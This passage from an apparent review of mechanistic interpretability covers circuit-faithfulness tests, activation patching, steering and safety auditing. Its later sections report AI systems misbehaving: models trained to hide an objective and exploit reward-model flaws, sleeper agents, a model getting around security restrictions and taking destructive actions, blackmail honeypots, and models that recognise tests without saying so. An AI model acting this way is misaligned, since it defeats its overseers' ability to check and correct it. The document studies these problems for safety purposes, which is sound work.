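GPT-2 small behaves much like this example. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler version that lacked the backup and negative name movers. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. On faithfulness alone, one would choose the simpler circuit. That choice would be a mistake, because when random sets of heads or whole classes of heads were removed from both the model and the simpler circuit, the model kept much more of the behaviour.

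The full circuit passed these checks but failed a harder one. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers built up $K$ one head at a time, always choosing the head that widened the gap most. They found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, so the researchers could learn little from them about what was missing. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes checking completeness with random ablations, the easier test that this circuit passed. Every head in the circuit passed the minimality test, some with an effect of only about 1%.

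A circuit can also do the task better than the full model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how models learn to label items from examples in the prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right label. When the labels were symbols, a larger set of 189 heads reached a margin of 0.89 by itself, compared with 0.55 for the intact model and −0.64 for a random set. The larger set probably leaves out heads that work against the right answer. If the aim is to explain the model, including its errors, the extra 0.34 counts against the circuit.

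### Components that take over

Backup heads are the main reason to test completeness. Of the eight that took over from the name movers in GPT-2 small, only four had closely resembled name movers before that, and one had been copying the wrong name. Wang and colleagues suspect that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that still work with parts missing.

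This problem, often called self-repair, also occurs in large language models. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues in which backup behaviour caused false negatives when researchers patched whole components. A sign of self-repair is that an ablation barely changes the output while other components' direct effects on the logits grow. Researchers can look for it by repeating path patching after the ablation, as Wang and colleagues did, and by removing similar components together.

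### Scores that depend on the ablation

All three criteria use $F(C)$, which depends on how one removes the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- what value to insert
- at which token positions to insert it
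- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

These choices can change what a test measures. The indirect-object circuit, for example, specifies particular connections, but its original test ablated whole heads. The heads that remained could still exchange information through connections that the circuit doesn't include. Restoring clean values in the circuit during a corrupted run has a similar problem, because the clean signal can also travel through connections outside the circuit. Corrupting every connection outside the circuit during a clean run prevents this. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

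The way an input is corrupted can even change where a behaviour appears to be located. Zhang and Nanda tested how GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. When they corrupted the landmark's name with random noise, the effect of restoring five MLP layers at a time peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped in another landmark's name, the peak almost disappeared. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped name.

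Faithfulness scores also depend on the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness for circuits that EAP, the single-gradient method, found on different versions of the indirect-object task. A circuit found on sentences that mention the answer first scored −0.12 on such sentences and 0.20 on sentences that mention it second. Both scores are poor, so this is weak evidence about how well good circuits transfer, but it shows that a single score for "the indirect-object task" can hide large differences between sentence types.

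*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is much stricter about where information may flow. Miller and colleagues describe its central step as rewriting the network as a tree with a separate branch for every path from input to output. A head that feeds several later components appears once on each path. The researcher can then replace activations on the paths outside the hypothesis with activations from other prompts, leave the proposed paths unchanged, and check whether the output changes. Ablating a component in the ordinary network would affect every path through it.

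The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so the full procedure is often impractical, and Miller and colleagues left it out of their own experiments. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can skip the attention layer or go through one of 12 heads, and then skip the MLP or go through it. That makes 26 options per layer and about $10^{17}$ paths over 12 layers.

### When the score picks the worse circuit

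Standard procedures make scores from different studies comparable. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller and colleagues, 2025) standardizes tests of how well a method locates circuits and the variables a model computes with, according to *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). But standardizing a misleading score doesn't correct it, and Geng and colleagues looked for cases where the wrong circuit scores higher on faithfulness.

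They began with fourteen circuits, four from published studies of pretrained transformers and ten from InterpBench, a collection of partly artificial transformers with known mechanisms. They made alternatives to each circuit, of the same size, by swapping some components for others. They then compared circuits in pairs on two measures, using separate sets of 100 prompts. The first was faithfulness, measured as KL divergence from the model's output. The second was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for the greater-than task, a valid year. They called a pair misranked if the circuit that scored worse on the second measure had the better faithfulness score.

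When the missing parts were filled in with values from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the edited pairs on the four pretrained-model tasks. For circuits that automated methods had produced for these tasks, the misranking rate was 13.2% to 24.4%, with EAP-IG at the upper end. On the greater-than task, using zeros instead of values from other prompts raised the rate for edited pairs from 4.4% to 53.4%.

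The misranking rates are less alarming than they look because many of the differences were small. Under resampling, half of the misranked edited pairs on the pretrained models differed by no more than one percentage point in their answers, and only 333 of 2,879 differed by five points or more. Some of these misrankings may be due to the small number of prompts. Geng and colleagues always used resampling to decide which circuit had the better answers, so the high misranking rates for zero ablation partly reflect disagreement between the two ablation methods and don't by themselves prove that resampling is right.

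Their follow-up experiment helps explain the misrankings. They took 100 misranked pairs of circuits that differed by at least half a point and restored some of the original model's signals outside both circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, gave the circuit with better answers the higher faithfulness score, including on new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets per pair, which gave them many chances to succeed, but in 60 cases they only needed to restore signals at about 5% of the places where signals from outside the circuit enter a component. Restoration corrected 49 of the 50 pairs that resampling had misranked, so a value taken from another real prompt can still be wrong for the current one.

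### Testing what an activation represents

A circuit explanation usually also includes a claim about what the circuit's parts represent. For example, the claim might be that, after "The keys near the cabinet", a few directions in the residual stream encode that the subject is plural. An *interchange intervention* tests this by taking the values along only those directions from a run on "The key near the cabinet" and copying them into the original run. If the claim is right, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are".

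The directions need not line up with individual neurons, so someone has to find them. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns them by gradient descent. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe how it works. The researcher first writes down a simple program that is supposed to match the model, here one with a variable for the subject's number. An invertible matrix $W$ then converts the activation into new coordinates, and a second matrix $D$ selects the few coordinates reserved for that variable. The intervention replaces those coordinates in the target run with the ones from the source run and converts the result back:

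$$\hat{h} = W^{-1}\left[(I - D)\,W h_{\text{target}} + D\,W h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

The model continues from $\hat{h}$. The program predicts the output after the swap, and training adjusts $W$ to make that output more likely while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tries new pairs of prompts and records how often the model gives the predicted answer. This rate is called interchange intervention accuracy.

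High accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swap was trained to produce those answers. If $W$ could be any nonlinear function, high accuracy would be almost no evidence for the explanation. Grant and colleagues cite a result by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map can align a network with any program. A linear map is safer, but it can still give misleading results.

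### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues show how. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on both prompts, though it would change the answer if it were anything else. Copying the whole activation from A into B turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0), which has no effect on the answer. Now patch only along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

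$$h_B + (v^{\top}h_A - v^{\top}h_B)\,v = (-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1) = (0,1)$$

The second number is now 1, so the answer changes. The direction seems to carry the difference between the prompts to the output, but the model never uses it that way. Half of the direction varies between the prompts without affecting anything, and the other half could affect the answer but doesn't vary.

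A direction may be illusory if patching it has a strong effect but patching the whole component that contains it has little effect. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find such a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small. It appeared to encode the positions of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the indirect-object circuit. They also used DAS to find a direction for the same information in the residual stream, where they consider the illusion less likely, and further experiments confirmed that direction.

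They connect this to fact editing, in which researchers change one weight matrix to alter a model's answer to a factual question, such as one about a landmark. Such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway even if the matrix never stored the fact, so a successful edit is poor evidence about where the model stores it.

One could object that both halves of the direction represent the name positions and normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is mathematically equivalent to their account, but think it implausible because it would require such a cancelling pair in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. Wu and colleagues dispute how common the illusion is in practice.

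### Activations the model would never produce

The patched activation in the example, (0, 1), doesn't occur on either prompt. Grant and colleagues argue that interventions often create activations that don't occur naturally. If the activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin, taking one coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the other from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.4r$ from its centre. They measured similar departures from natural activations when patching with average differences between classes, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, or using DAS. Some published experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

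An unnatural activation does no harm if later layers ignore whatever is unnatural about it. In other cases it can produce the expected answer by a route the model never normally takes. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of these three units is active:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

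ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Natural A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates $u_1$, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates $u_2$. Natural B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and neither activates any unit. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to either B activation changes the decision to A, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the output alone. The change happens through $u_1$ for the second B activation, as it might naturally, but only through $u_3$ for the first, and no natural input activates $u_3$.

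Something similar may explain an odd result from Zhang and Nanda. Head 0.10 in GPT-2 small normally helps with the indirect-object task by detecting the repeated name. When they added noise to that name, the head appeared to hurt performance in patching experiments. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, probably because the head is in the first layer and receives the noise directly.

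Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range, and testing it in several contexts, because a patch that looks harmless in one context may change behaviour in another. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) follows the first recommendation for patches in Gemma 3. The patched activations had almost the same direction as the originals (cosine similarity above 0.99) and were within 10% of their length. More convincingly, patching one token position recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next position disturbed the activations about as much and recovered nothing.

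That comparison with a second position is important because staying close to natural activations isn't enough. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed whether a successful patch had depended on them. Liu and Chen then tested whether an activation's distance from natural ones could identify the false successes, which did depend on the pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", false successes tended to look more natural than genuine ones. Two common distance measures ranked the false success as the more unusual of the two only 21% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

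DAS was especially prone to using these pathways. For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on them. In GPT-2 small, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share to under 5%.

Liu and Chen also propose a better test. They repeat the patched run while holding later neurons within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the model's preference disappears. For those three kinds of pathway, the size of this loss ranked false successes above genuine ones at least 82% of the time. The test did much worse on the fourth kind, in which 128 neurons each stay within their normal range and only their combination is unnatural.

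In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions failed this test. Even when the researchers stopped DAS from using the most obvious directions in Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes failed, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that a genuine signal may be spread over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement failed under the same restriction. These results are reassuring about ordinary patching, but only for pathways that push neurons out of their usual range. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of false successes from such pathways but at most 2.6% of those that used only unusual combinations.

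### What a careful report can claim

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a successful patch doesn't prove that the patched variable is the only cause of a behaviour, and a failed patch doesn't prove that it is irrelevant. Researchers reporting a circuit should therefore name the model, prompts, ablation and score they used, and the components they left out of the search. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, for example, claims completeness only within the layers where the mechanism operates.

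Such limits matter more when the search finds nothing, because people may take the result as evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an auditor patches every attention head in a model, one at a time, and none affects whether the model gives a deceptive answer. The mechanism could still be in the MLP layers, or in two heads that can each replace the other, or it could operate only on prompts the auditor didn't try. The auditor can't test every combination of heads, since even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. The auditor can report only that this intervention revealed no such circuit among the components examined, on the prompts tested.

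## Using internal interventions to make transformers safer

An auditor who cannot rule out a deceptive mechanism may still be able to make the model deceive less, or notice when it does, without a full account of the computation. Knowing a *direction*, a vector in the residual stream along which activations differ between, say, flattering and frank answers, can be enough to change a behaviour. A probe may be enough to detect one. Finding a circuit takes far more work, so it should let the auditor do something that a direction or a probe doesn't.

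*Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) collects nearly 70 works that apply interpretation methods to hallucination, harmful requests, bias or leaks of private data. Few of the best-known results in this area depend on a full circuit, meaning components and the connections between them.

### Steering behaviour

Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who fainted to go to hospital. The patient replies that it was probably just stress, and the chatbot backs down. To make it firmer, a developer writes $k$ pairs of texts, one text in each pair standing by an assessment under pressure ($x_j^+$) and the other giving in ($x_j^-$). The developer runs both through the model and averages the differences between their residual-stream activations at one layer:

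$$v = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[h(x_j^+) - h(x_j^-)\right], \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is a *steering vector*. While the chatbot writes its answer, the software adds $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$ that the developer chooses, to the stream at that layer for every token. Rimsky and colleagues (2024) named this method *contrastive activation addition* in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They used it to increase or decrease sycophancy and other behaviours in Llama 2 chat models, and found that it had an effect even on top of a system prompt or fine-tuning. The method needs no retraining and almost no extra computation.

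It also needs no circuit. The developer doesn't have to know which heads write the direction or which later layers read it.

A system prompt that tells the chatbot to stand by its medical advice takes even less work than a steering vector. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, using hundreds of concepts. A language model rated each output on whether it expressed the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an output that expressed the concept in broken English scored zero. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with SAE features did much worse than either, and also worse than steering with a simple difference of averages.

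These results count against the hope that SAE features would be the natural controls for a model. They are weaker evidence about safety, because most of the concepts were topics that a text can mention, and prompting a model to mention a topic is easy. Prompting a model not to flatter the user may work less well if the model doesn't classify its own answers as flattery.

A more serious problem is that steering can stop working in deployment without any sign, because the software still adds the vector and raises no error. Barez and colleagues report that vectors made from one set of examples often lose their effect on related tasks, which suggests that they partly capture surface patterns in the examples. If every firm answer in the chatbot's pairs begins with "I", the average difference will include whatever distinguishes texts that begin with "I". The vector may then push in a direction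 that has little to do with firmness when the chatbot gets a new kind of request or one in another language.

A vector's average effect can hide the prompts on which it makes the chatbot less safe. Suppose a vector raises the logit difference for the firm answer by 2 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 30%. The average effect is +1.1, but on almost a third of prompts, patients get a chatbot that gives in more easily than before. A developer would need to look at the distribution of effects across prompts and keep checking it on real traffic.

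### When a safety feature also carries something else

Steering can also work as intended but have side effects. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied one such effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each model potentially harmful questions in eight languages and had language models judge whether the answers were harmful. At every layer, they then selected the five SAE features whose strength at the end of the prompt best predicted a harmful answer, and the five that best identified the prompt's language.

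Two features can have different labels but write in nearly the same direction, so Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared the directions. For each of the five safety features, they took the highest cosine similarity with any language feature, then averaged the five values. A result near 1 means removing the safety features would also remove part of what identifies the language.

For Hindi, the similarity at the layers they chose was 0.52 in Llama and 0.54 in Qwen, but only 0.04 in Gemma. They then set the five harm-related features to zero for the first 100 tokens of each answer. All three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen often stopped writing in Hindi, while Gemma mostly kept to it. Judges rated 95% of Gemma's answers fully fluent, compared with 79% of Qwen's and 76% of Llama's.

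The difference was even clearer when the researchers replaced the harm-related features for Vietnamese with those for Chinese and suppressed the Vietnamese features linked to harmless answers. The share of lines in Vietnamese hardly changed in Llama, where the two languages' features had a similarity of 0.03, but fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen, where the similarity was 0.81. Harmful answers in Qwen fell by only 4 percentage points, so a Vietnamese speaker would have been much less able to read the answers and only slightly safer. When the researchers chose safety features at right angles to the language features, the model kept writing Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by only 12% in relative terms instead of 20%.

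Once the features are known, a developer can compute the similarity from the SAE's weights before generating any text. This would be a useful warning, but the evidence covers only a handful of interventions. The measure also doesn't order close cases correctly. Qwen's Hindi features were slightly more entangled than Llama's, yet Qwen's answers were slightly more fluent. Gemma's SAEs also came from a different source than the other two models', so differences between the SAEs could explain some of the contrast.

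Still, the study shows that testing only for harmful answers would miss side effects on fluency. Strengthening features linked to harmless answers had only a small side effect at layer 18 of Llama, where these features had little in common with those for German. It cut harmful German answers by 12 points, and 92% of the answers remained fully fluent.

### Protecting refusal during further training

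Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can weaken refusal even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Internal methods may help because refusal depends on a small part of the model's internal activity. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on a direction of this kind. Upadhyaya and Sikdar cite later work in which a refusal direction found in English also applied to other languages. Barez and colleagues warn that the same knowledge can also help people weaken a model's safeguards.

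Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, tried to use circuit analysis to keep models safe during self-evolution, in which a model improves by training on problems and answers that it generates itself. One such method rewarded reasoning but did nothing to preserve refusal. After 500 steps, Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on harmful requests had dropped from 99% to 70%, Gemma-2-2B's from 99% to 75%, and Llama-3.2-1B's from 96% to 72%.

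To find what should be preserved, Liu and colleagues broke the MLP layers into transcoder features and estimated how much each feature $i$ contributed to refusal:

$$\text{score}_i = f_i\,\frac{\partial \log p(\text{refuse} \mid x)}{\partial f_i}$$

This is an attribution-patching estimate, with zero as the replacement value. Liu and colleagues traced features on 1,429 harmful prompts from three collections and kept the features that mattered in all three, which makes it less likely that a feature reflects one collection's wording. Between 1.2% and 1.8% of all features remained. They call this set a safety circuit, although it is a list of features and they don't use the connections between them.

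On 520 harmful requests from a fourth collection, Llama refused 96.2% with the set of features at normal strength and 48.7% with the set at zero. Rescaling random sets of the same size changed the refusal rate by up to 8 points in either direction, with no trend. This control is important because setting features to zero could have made the model worse at everything, including refusal.

The features matter for refusal, but they aren't the whole mechanism, since the model still refused almost half of the requests without them. On these numbers, the set is necessary for refusing only some requests, although Liu and colleagues call it necessary for refusal.

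During further training, they then penalized any change in these features. In the simplest version of their penalty, with $f_i^0$ for the feature's strength in the original model, training maximizes

$$\text{reward} - \lambda \sum_{i \in S} \frac{(f_i - f_i^0)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The sum runs over the safety features $S$, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty against the reward for better reasoning. All other features may change freely. With this anchor, refusal stayed above 95% in all three models, and their reasoning improved about as much as without it. Gemma-2-9B kept a refusal rate of 98.5% but lost 0.14 points on the capability score. After 5,000 steps, the anchored Gemma-2-2B still refused 95.8% of harmful requests, compared with 61.2% for the unanchored version.

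The anchor did have a cost, which these scores leave out. Liu and colleagues also counted how often the Llama model refused harmless requests. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it refused about 90% of harmful requests, and they needed $\lambda = 0.8$ to get above 95%. By then refusals of harmless requests were rising sharply, and the researchers say only that the rate stayed below 18%. An assistant that turned away anything close to one harmless request in six would annoy most of its users. (The paper elsewhere gives the setting as 0.1, so it isn't clear which value produced the main results.)

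Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that refusal can't change much while the penalty stays small. It relies on an assumption that I find hard to accept — namely

 that the probability of refusal stays the same function of these features throughout training. But training also changes the later layers that read them. Suppose a later layer multiplies a safety feature by 1.5 to get the logit for refusing over complying, and the feature has strength 2. The logit is 3 and the model refuses with a probability of 95%. If training lowers the multiplier to 0.5, the probability drops to 73%, although the feature hasn't moved and the penalty is zero. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

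The comparison doesn't show whether the method needed a circuit. The only alternative tested was a separate reward model that penalized unsafe outputs. It protected refusal less well and slowed the gains in reasoning. Liu and colleagues didn't try mixing ordinary refusal examples into the training data, which is probably what most developers would do first, or anchoring the single refusal direction, which would need no transcoders. If either worked as well, the extra work of building the feature set would be unnecessary.

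Reading a model's activations, without changing them, may also give early warning of misalignment. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which activations recorded before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned a model would be afterwards, and another in which certain features sometimes revealed misalignment before behavioural tests did.

### Removing or editing knowledge

Steering has to be applied every time the model runs, whereas editing changes the weights once. The best-known editing method is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to change a single fact. It locates the fact by activation patching with noise-corrupted prompts, then edits the MLP layer whose patched activations best restore the original answer.

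ROME treats the layer's output matrix $W$ as a store that returns a value when it receives a key. Let $k$ be the key for the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and let $v^*$ be a value that would make the model give the new answer. The edit is

$$W \leftarrow W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}k}.$$

Multiplying the new matrix by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. The vector $u$ is chosen so that keys for other subjects return nearly the same values as before.

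Barez and colleagues report that ROME and its successor MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, substantially damaged models' general abilities. Newer methods such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit cause much less damage. But dormant pathways and noise-corrupted prompts remain a problem, so neither a successful edit nor ROME's location step is good evidence of where the model stores a fact.

For safety, developers more often want to remove a whole area of dangerous knowledge from a model than to change one fact. PISCES, a method from Barez and colleagues, uses SAE features to do this. It finds the features that represent the unwanted concept, then checks each vector that an MLP layer can write to the residual stream. If a vector contains one of those features, PISCES rewrites the vector with the feature's sign reversed, and it leaves the other vectors unchanged. The method requires a good set of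 features for the concept, but developers don't need to know how the model uses them.

Some of the knowledge may remain accessible through prompts that nobody tested, and as with steering, no signal shows that the removal has failed. A developer who controls the original training can more simply leave the dangerous material out of the data. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on filtered data need substantially more fine-tuning to recover the missing knowledge. Editing is useful for models that already exist, since filtering can't help with those.

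### Auditing for hidden objectives

Auditing a model is harder than editing one, because the auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) made this task into a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed the reward models used in its training would rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it. Part of the training used invented documents that described flaws in such reward models. One invented flaw was rating recipes higher if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective when asked.

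Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the objective using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of that data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and did not find it.

This is a rare realistic test with a known answer, and it shows that access matters. How much interpretability contributed is unclear, because the successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents about the flaws the model was exploiting. A fairer test of the internal tools would give one team the weights without the data. An outside auditor would often have less access than any of the three successful teams.

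Other comparisons are less favourable to the more elaborate tools. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds absent from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream outperformed probes limited to a few SAE features, by a wider margin on the unfamiliar prompts. The team gave SAE research a lower priority as a result. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that current tools for reading activations gave automated auditing agents no clear advantage over agents that only questioned the model.

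Simple probes, on the other hand, have had some success. Barez and colleagues point to work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. Standard behavioural tests did not reveal the misbehaviour, but probes could detect it from the activations. This may not extend to deception that arises by itself, since deliberate training on a trigger may leave an unusually clear trace.

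A probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, but SAE features can reveal things that nobody thought to label. Anthropic has used them in roughly this way. *White-Box Interpretability* is an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which is Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. It describes an automated pipeline that flagged training transcripts in which selected features were in the top 1% of their usual range. The flagged transcripts included episodes of manipulation and of getting around security restrictions. In one, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model proposed emptying some files because it couldn't delete them. Anthropic used much the same procedure for Claude Opus 4.7.

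A percentile threshold flags something in every batch, whether or not anything is wrong, so the pipeline is a way to choose which transcripts people should read. This is useful when there are too many to read them all, but knowing how useful would require comparing the pipeline with another language model that reads the transcripts and flags suspicious ones. The label "guilt" doesn't establish that the model feels anything or that the feature affected what it did.

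Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions while it carried them out. If this is right, the model already has information about what is forbidden, so teaching it that wouldn't solve the problem. It would need training that gives the information more influence over its actions.

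### Checking whether a model behaves differently in tests

Safety tests are less informative if the model can tell that they are tests. Developers can check the model's written reasoning for signs of this, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If researchers can find a direction in the model's activations that represents "this is a test", they can subtract it and see what the model does without it, which behavioural testing can't easily show.

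Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers looked at how the model's internal representations changed during training, then suppressed those related to evaluation. They ran the model through honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems safe to do so. In one, a series of emails gives the model an opportunity for blackmail. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, a news report on the card, says that after the suppression the model mentioned being tested much less often and sometimes misbehaved more. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that one misalignment score went from 0% to 8%.

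The review calls 8% the more believable figure. The 8% is a reason to distrust the 0%, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. Subtracting a vector can also disturb the model in ways unrelated to tests, so researchers need to compare the increase with the effect of subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size. The direction that represents "this is a test" may also represent "this email looks fake" or "somebody is trying to trick me", which are useful concepts outside tests too.

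Anthropic raised this last possibility for Claude Opus 4.6, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing the representations of evaluation modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, with limited effects on other tests. One reading is that the model would be easier to misuse in deployment than in tests. Another is that checking for a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also do this with real users, and the suppression merely removed a safeguard. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to measure how active the same representations are during real attempts at misuse. If they are as active as in the tests, the second reading is more likely.

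Steering may also not suppress evaluation awareness completely. Mowshowitz reports that it made Opus 4.6 talk less about being tested but had less effect on the model's unspoken awareness. A model that still recognises the test but no longer mentions it would be falsely reassuring. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic again found significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always verbalize, and introduced more detailed measurements of it.

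This work used directions and probes and didn't require a circuit. It is probably the best example so far of using an internal method to answer a safety question that prompting can't. Telling the model "this is not a test" in the prompt may well make it more likely to treat the situation as a test.

### The pragmatic reply

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept most of the unfavourable comparisons and have changed their approach because of them. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes their position as being that researchers should stop relying on complete reverse engineering and test their tools on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems chosen because progress on them should bring progress on safety. If a probe or a prompt solves the task, researchers should use it. Barez and colleagues call this pragmatic interpretability and contrast it with ambitious interpretability,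 which aims to explain the mechanism completely.

On this view, the field should want results like those from AxBench and the SAE work, because they show early which tools to drop. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is a success by the same standard, because it changed how much weight people should give a safety test without anyone having to explain how the model recognises such a test.

The computing power required also supports the pragmatists' position. According to Barez and colleagues, training cross-layer transcoders on a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and leading models are far larger. Those resources could go into behavioural safeguards or safety training instead.

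*Balancing Rigor and Utility* agrees with the general direction but objects that the approach has no good way to detect when a proxy task stops tracking safety. For example, a team might see only progress as it raises a lie detector's accuracy on simple factual lies from 90% to 99%, even though the lies that matter, about a model's own plans, depend on representations that the test set never touches. Nanda and colleagues mention the risk that a measure loses its value once people optimize for it, but the review finds their treatment too brief.

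A circuit could help here by showing whether the detector reads something that the model uses when it lies. This is a good reason to do some circuit analysis alongside methods that take less work, although there is little evidence so far that it helps. The anchoring study comes closest to a safety result based on a circuit, but it used a list of features without their connections and didn't test whether a single direction would have been enough.

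## Finding circuits in Mamba and other state-space models

Circuit analysis of transformers relies heavily on attention heads, because only they move information between tokens and each has a pattern of weights that researchers can inspect. Mamba has no attention heads, but in 2024 several groups tried the transformer methods on Mamba models with fewer than three billion parameters. These early studies show that the methods can work on Mamba, though they leave much of its computation unexplained.

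Mamba has the same residual stream as a transformer, so researchers can still corrupt a single connection between two layers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do this by subtracting the earlier layer's output from the later layer's input and adding the output the earlier layer produces on the corrupted prompt. They edit a copy of the later layer's input, because a change to the stream itself would also reach every subsequent layer. The 48-layer Mamba-370m has 1,225 such connections, counting the embedding and the final output as nodes, while the smaller GPT-2 small has 32,491. The search therefore takes little compute, but the result is coarse because the smallest component in Mamba's graph is a whole layer.

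### Where to intervene in a Mamba layer

A finer analysis has to examine the short convolution and the recurrent state, the parts of the layer that move information between tokens. The convolution feeds the state, so corrupting the convolution's input also corrupts the state, but corrupting the state doesn't affect the convolution.

| Place | What a change there affects |
|---|---|
| Layer input | Everything the layer computes from that position, including the gate |
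| Input to the convolution | The convolution's output at this position and the next three, and through it the state |
| One term of the convolution | What one position receives from one particular neighbour |
| Input to the state-space update | What the layer writes to the state, and the coefficients it computes from that input |
| Recurrent state after a token | Everything later tokens can learn through the state about that token and the ones before it |
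| Token-to-token weight | What one token receives from one earlier position through the state |
| Gate | How strongly the layer's result counts at one position |
| Layer output | What the layer adds to the residual stream at one position |

The model never stores the token-to-token weight, but researchers can compute it by unrolling the recurrence. For each channel it is

$$M_{t,s} = C_t\,(A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1})\,B_s,$$

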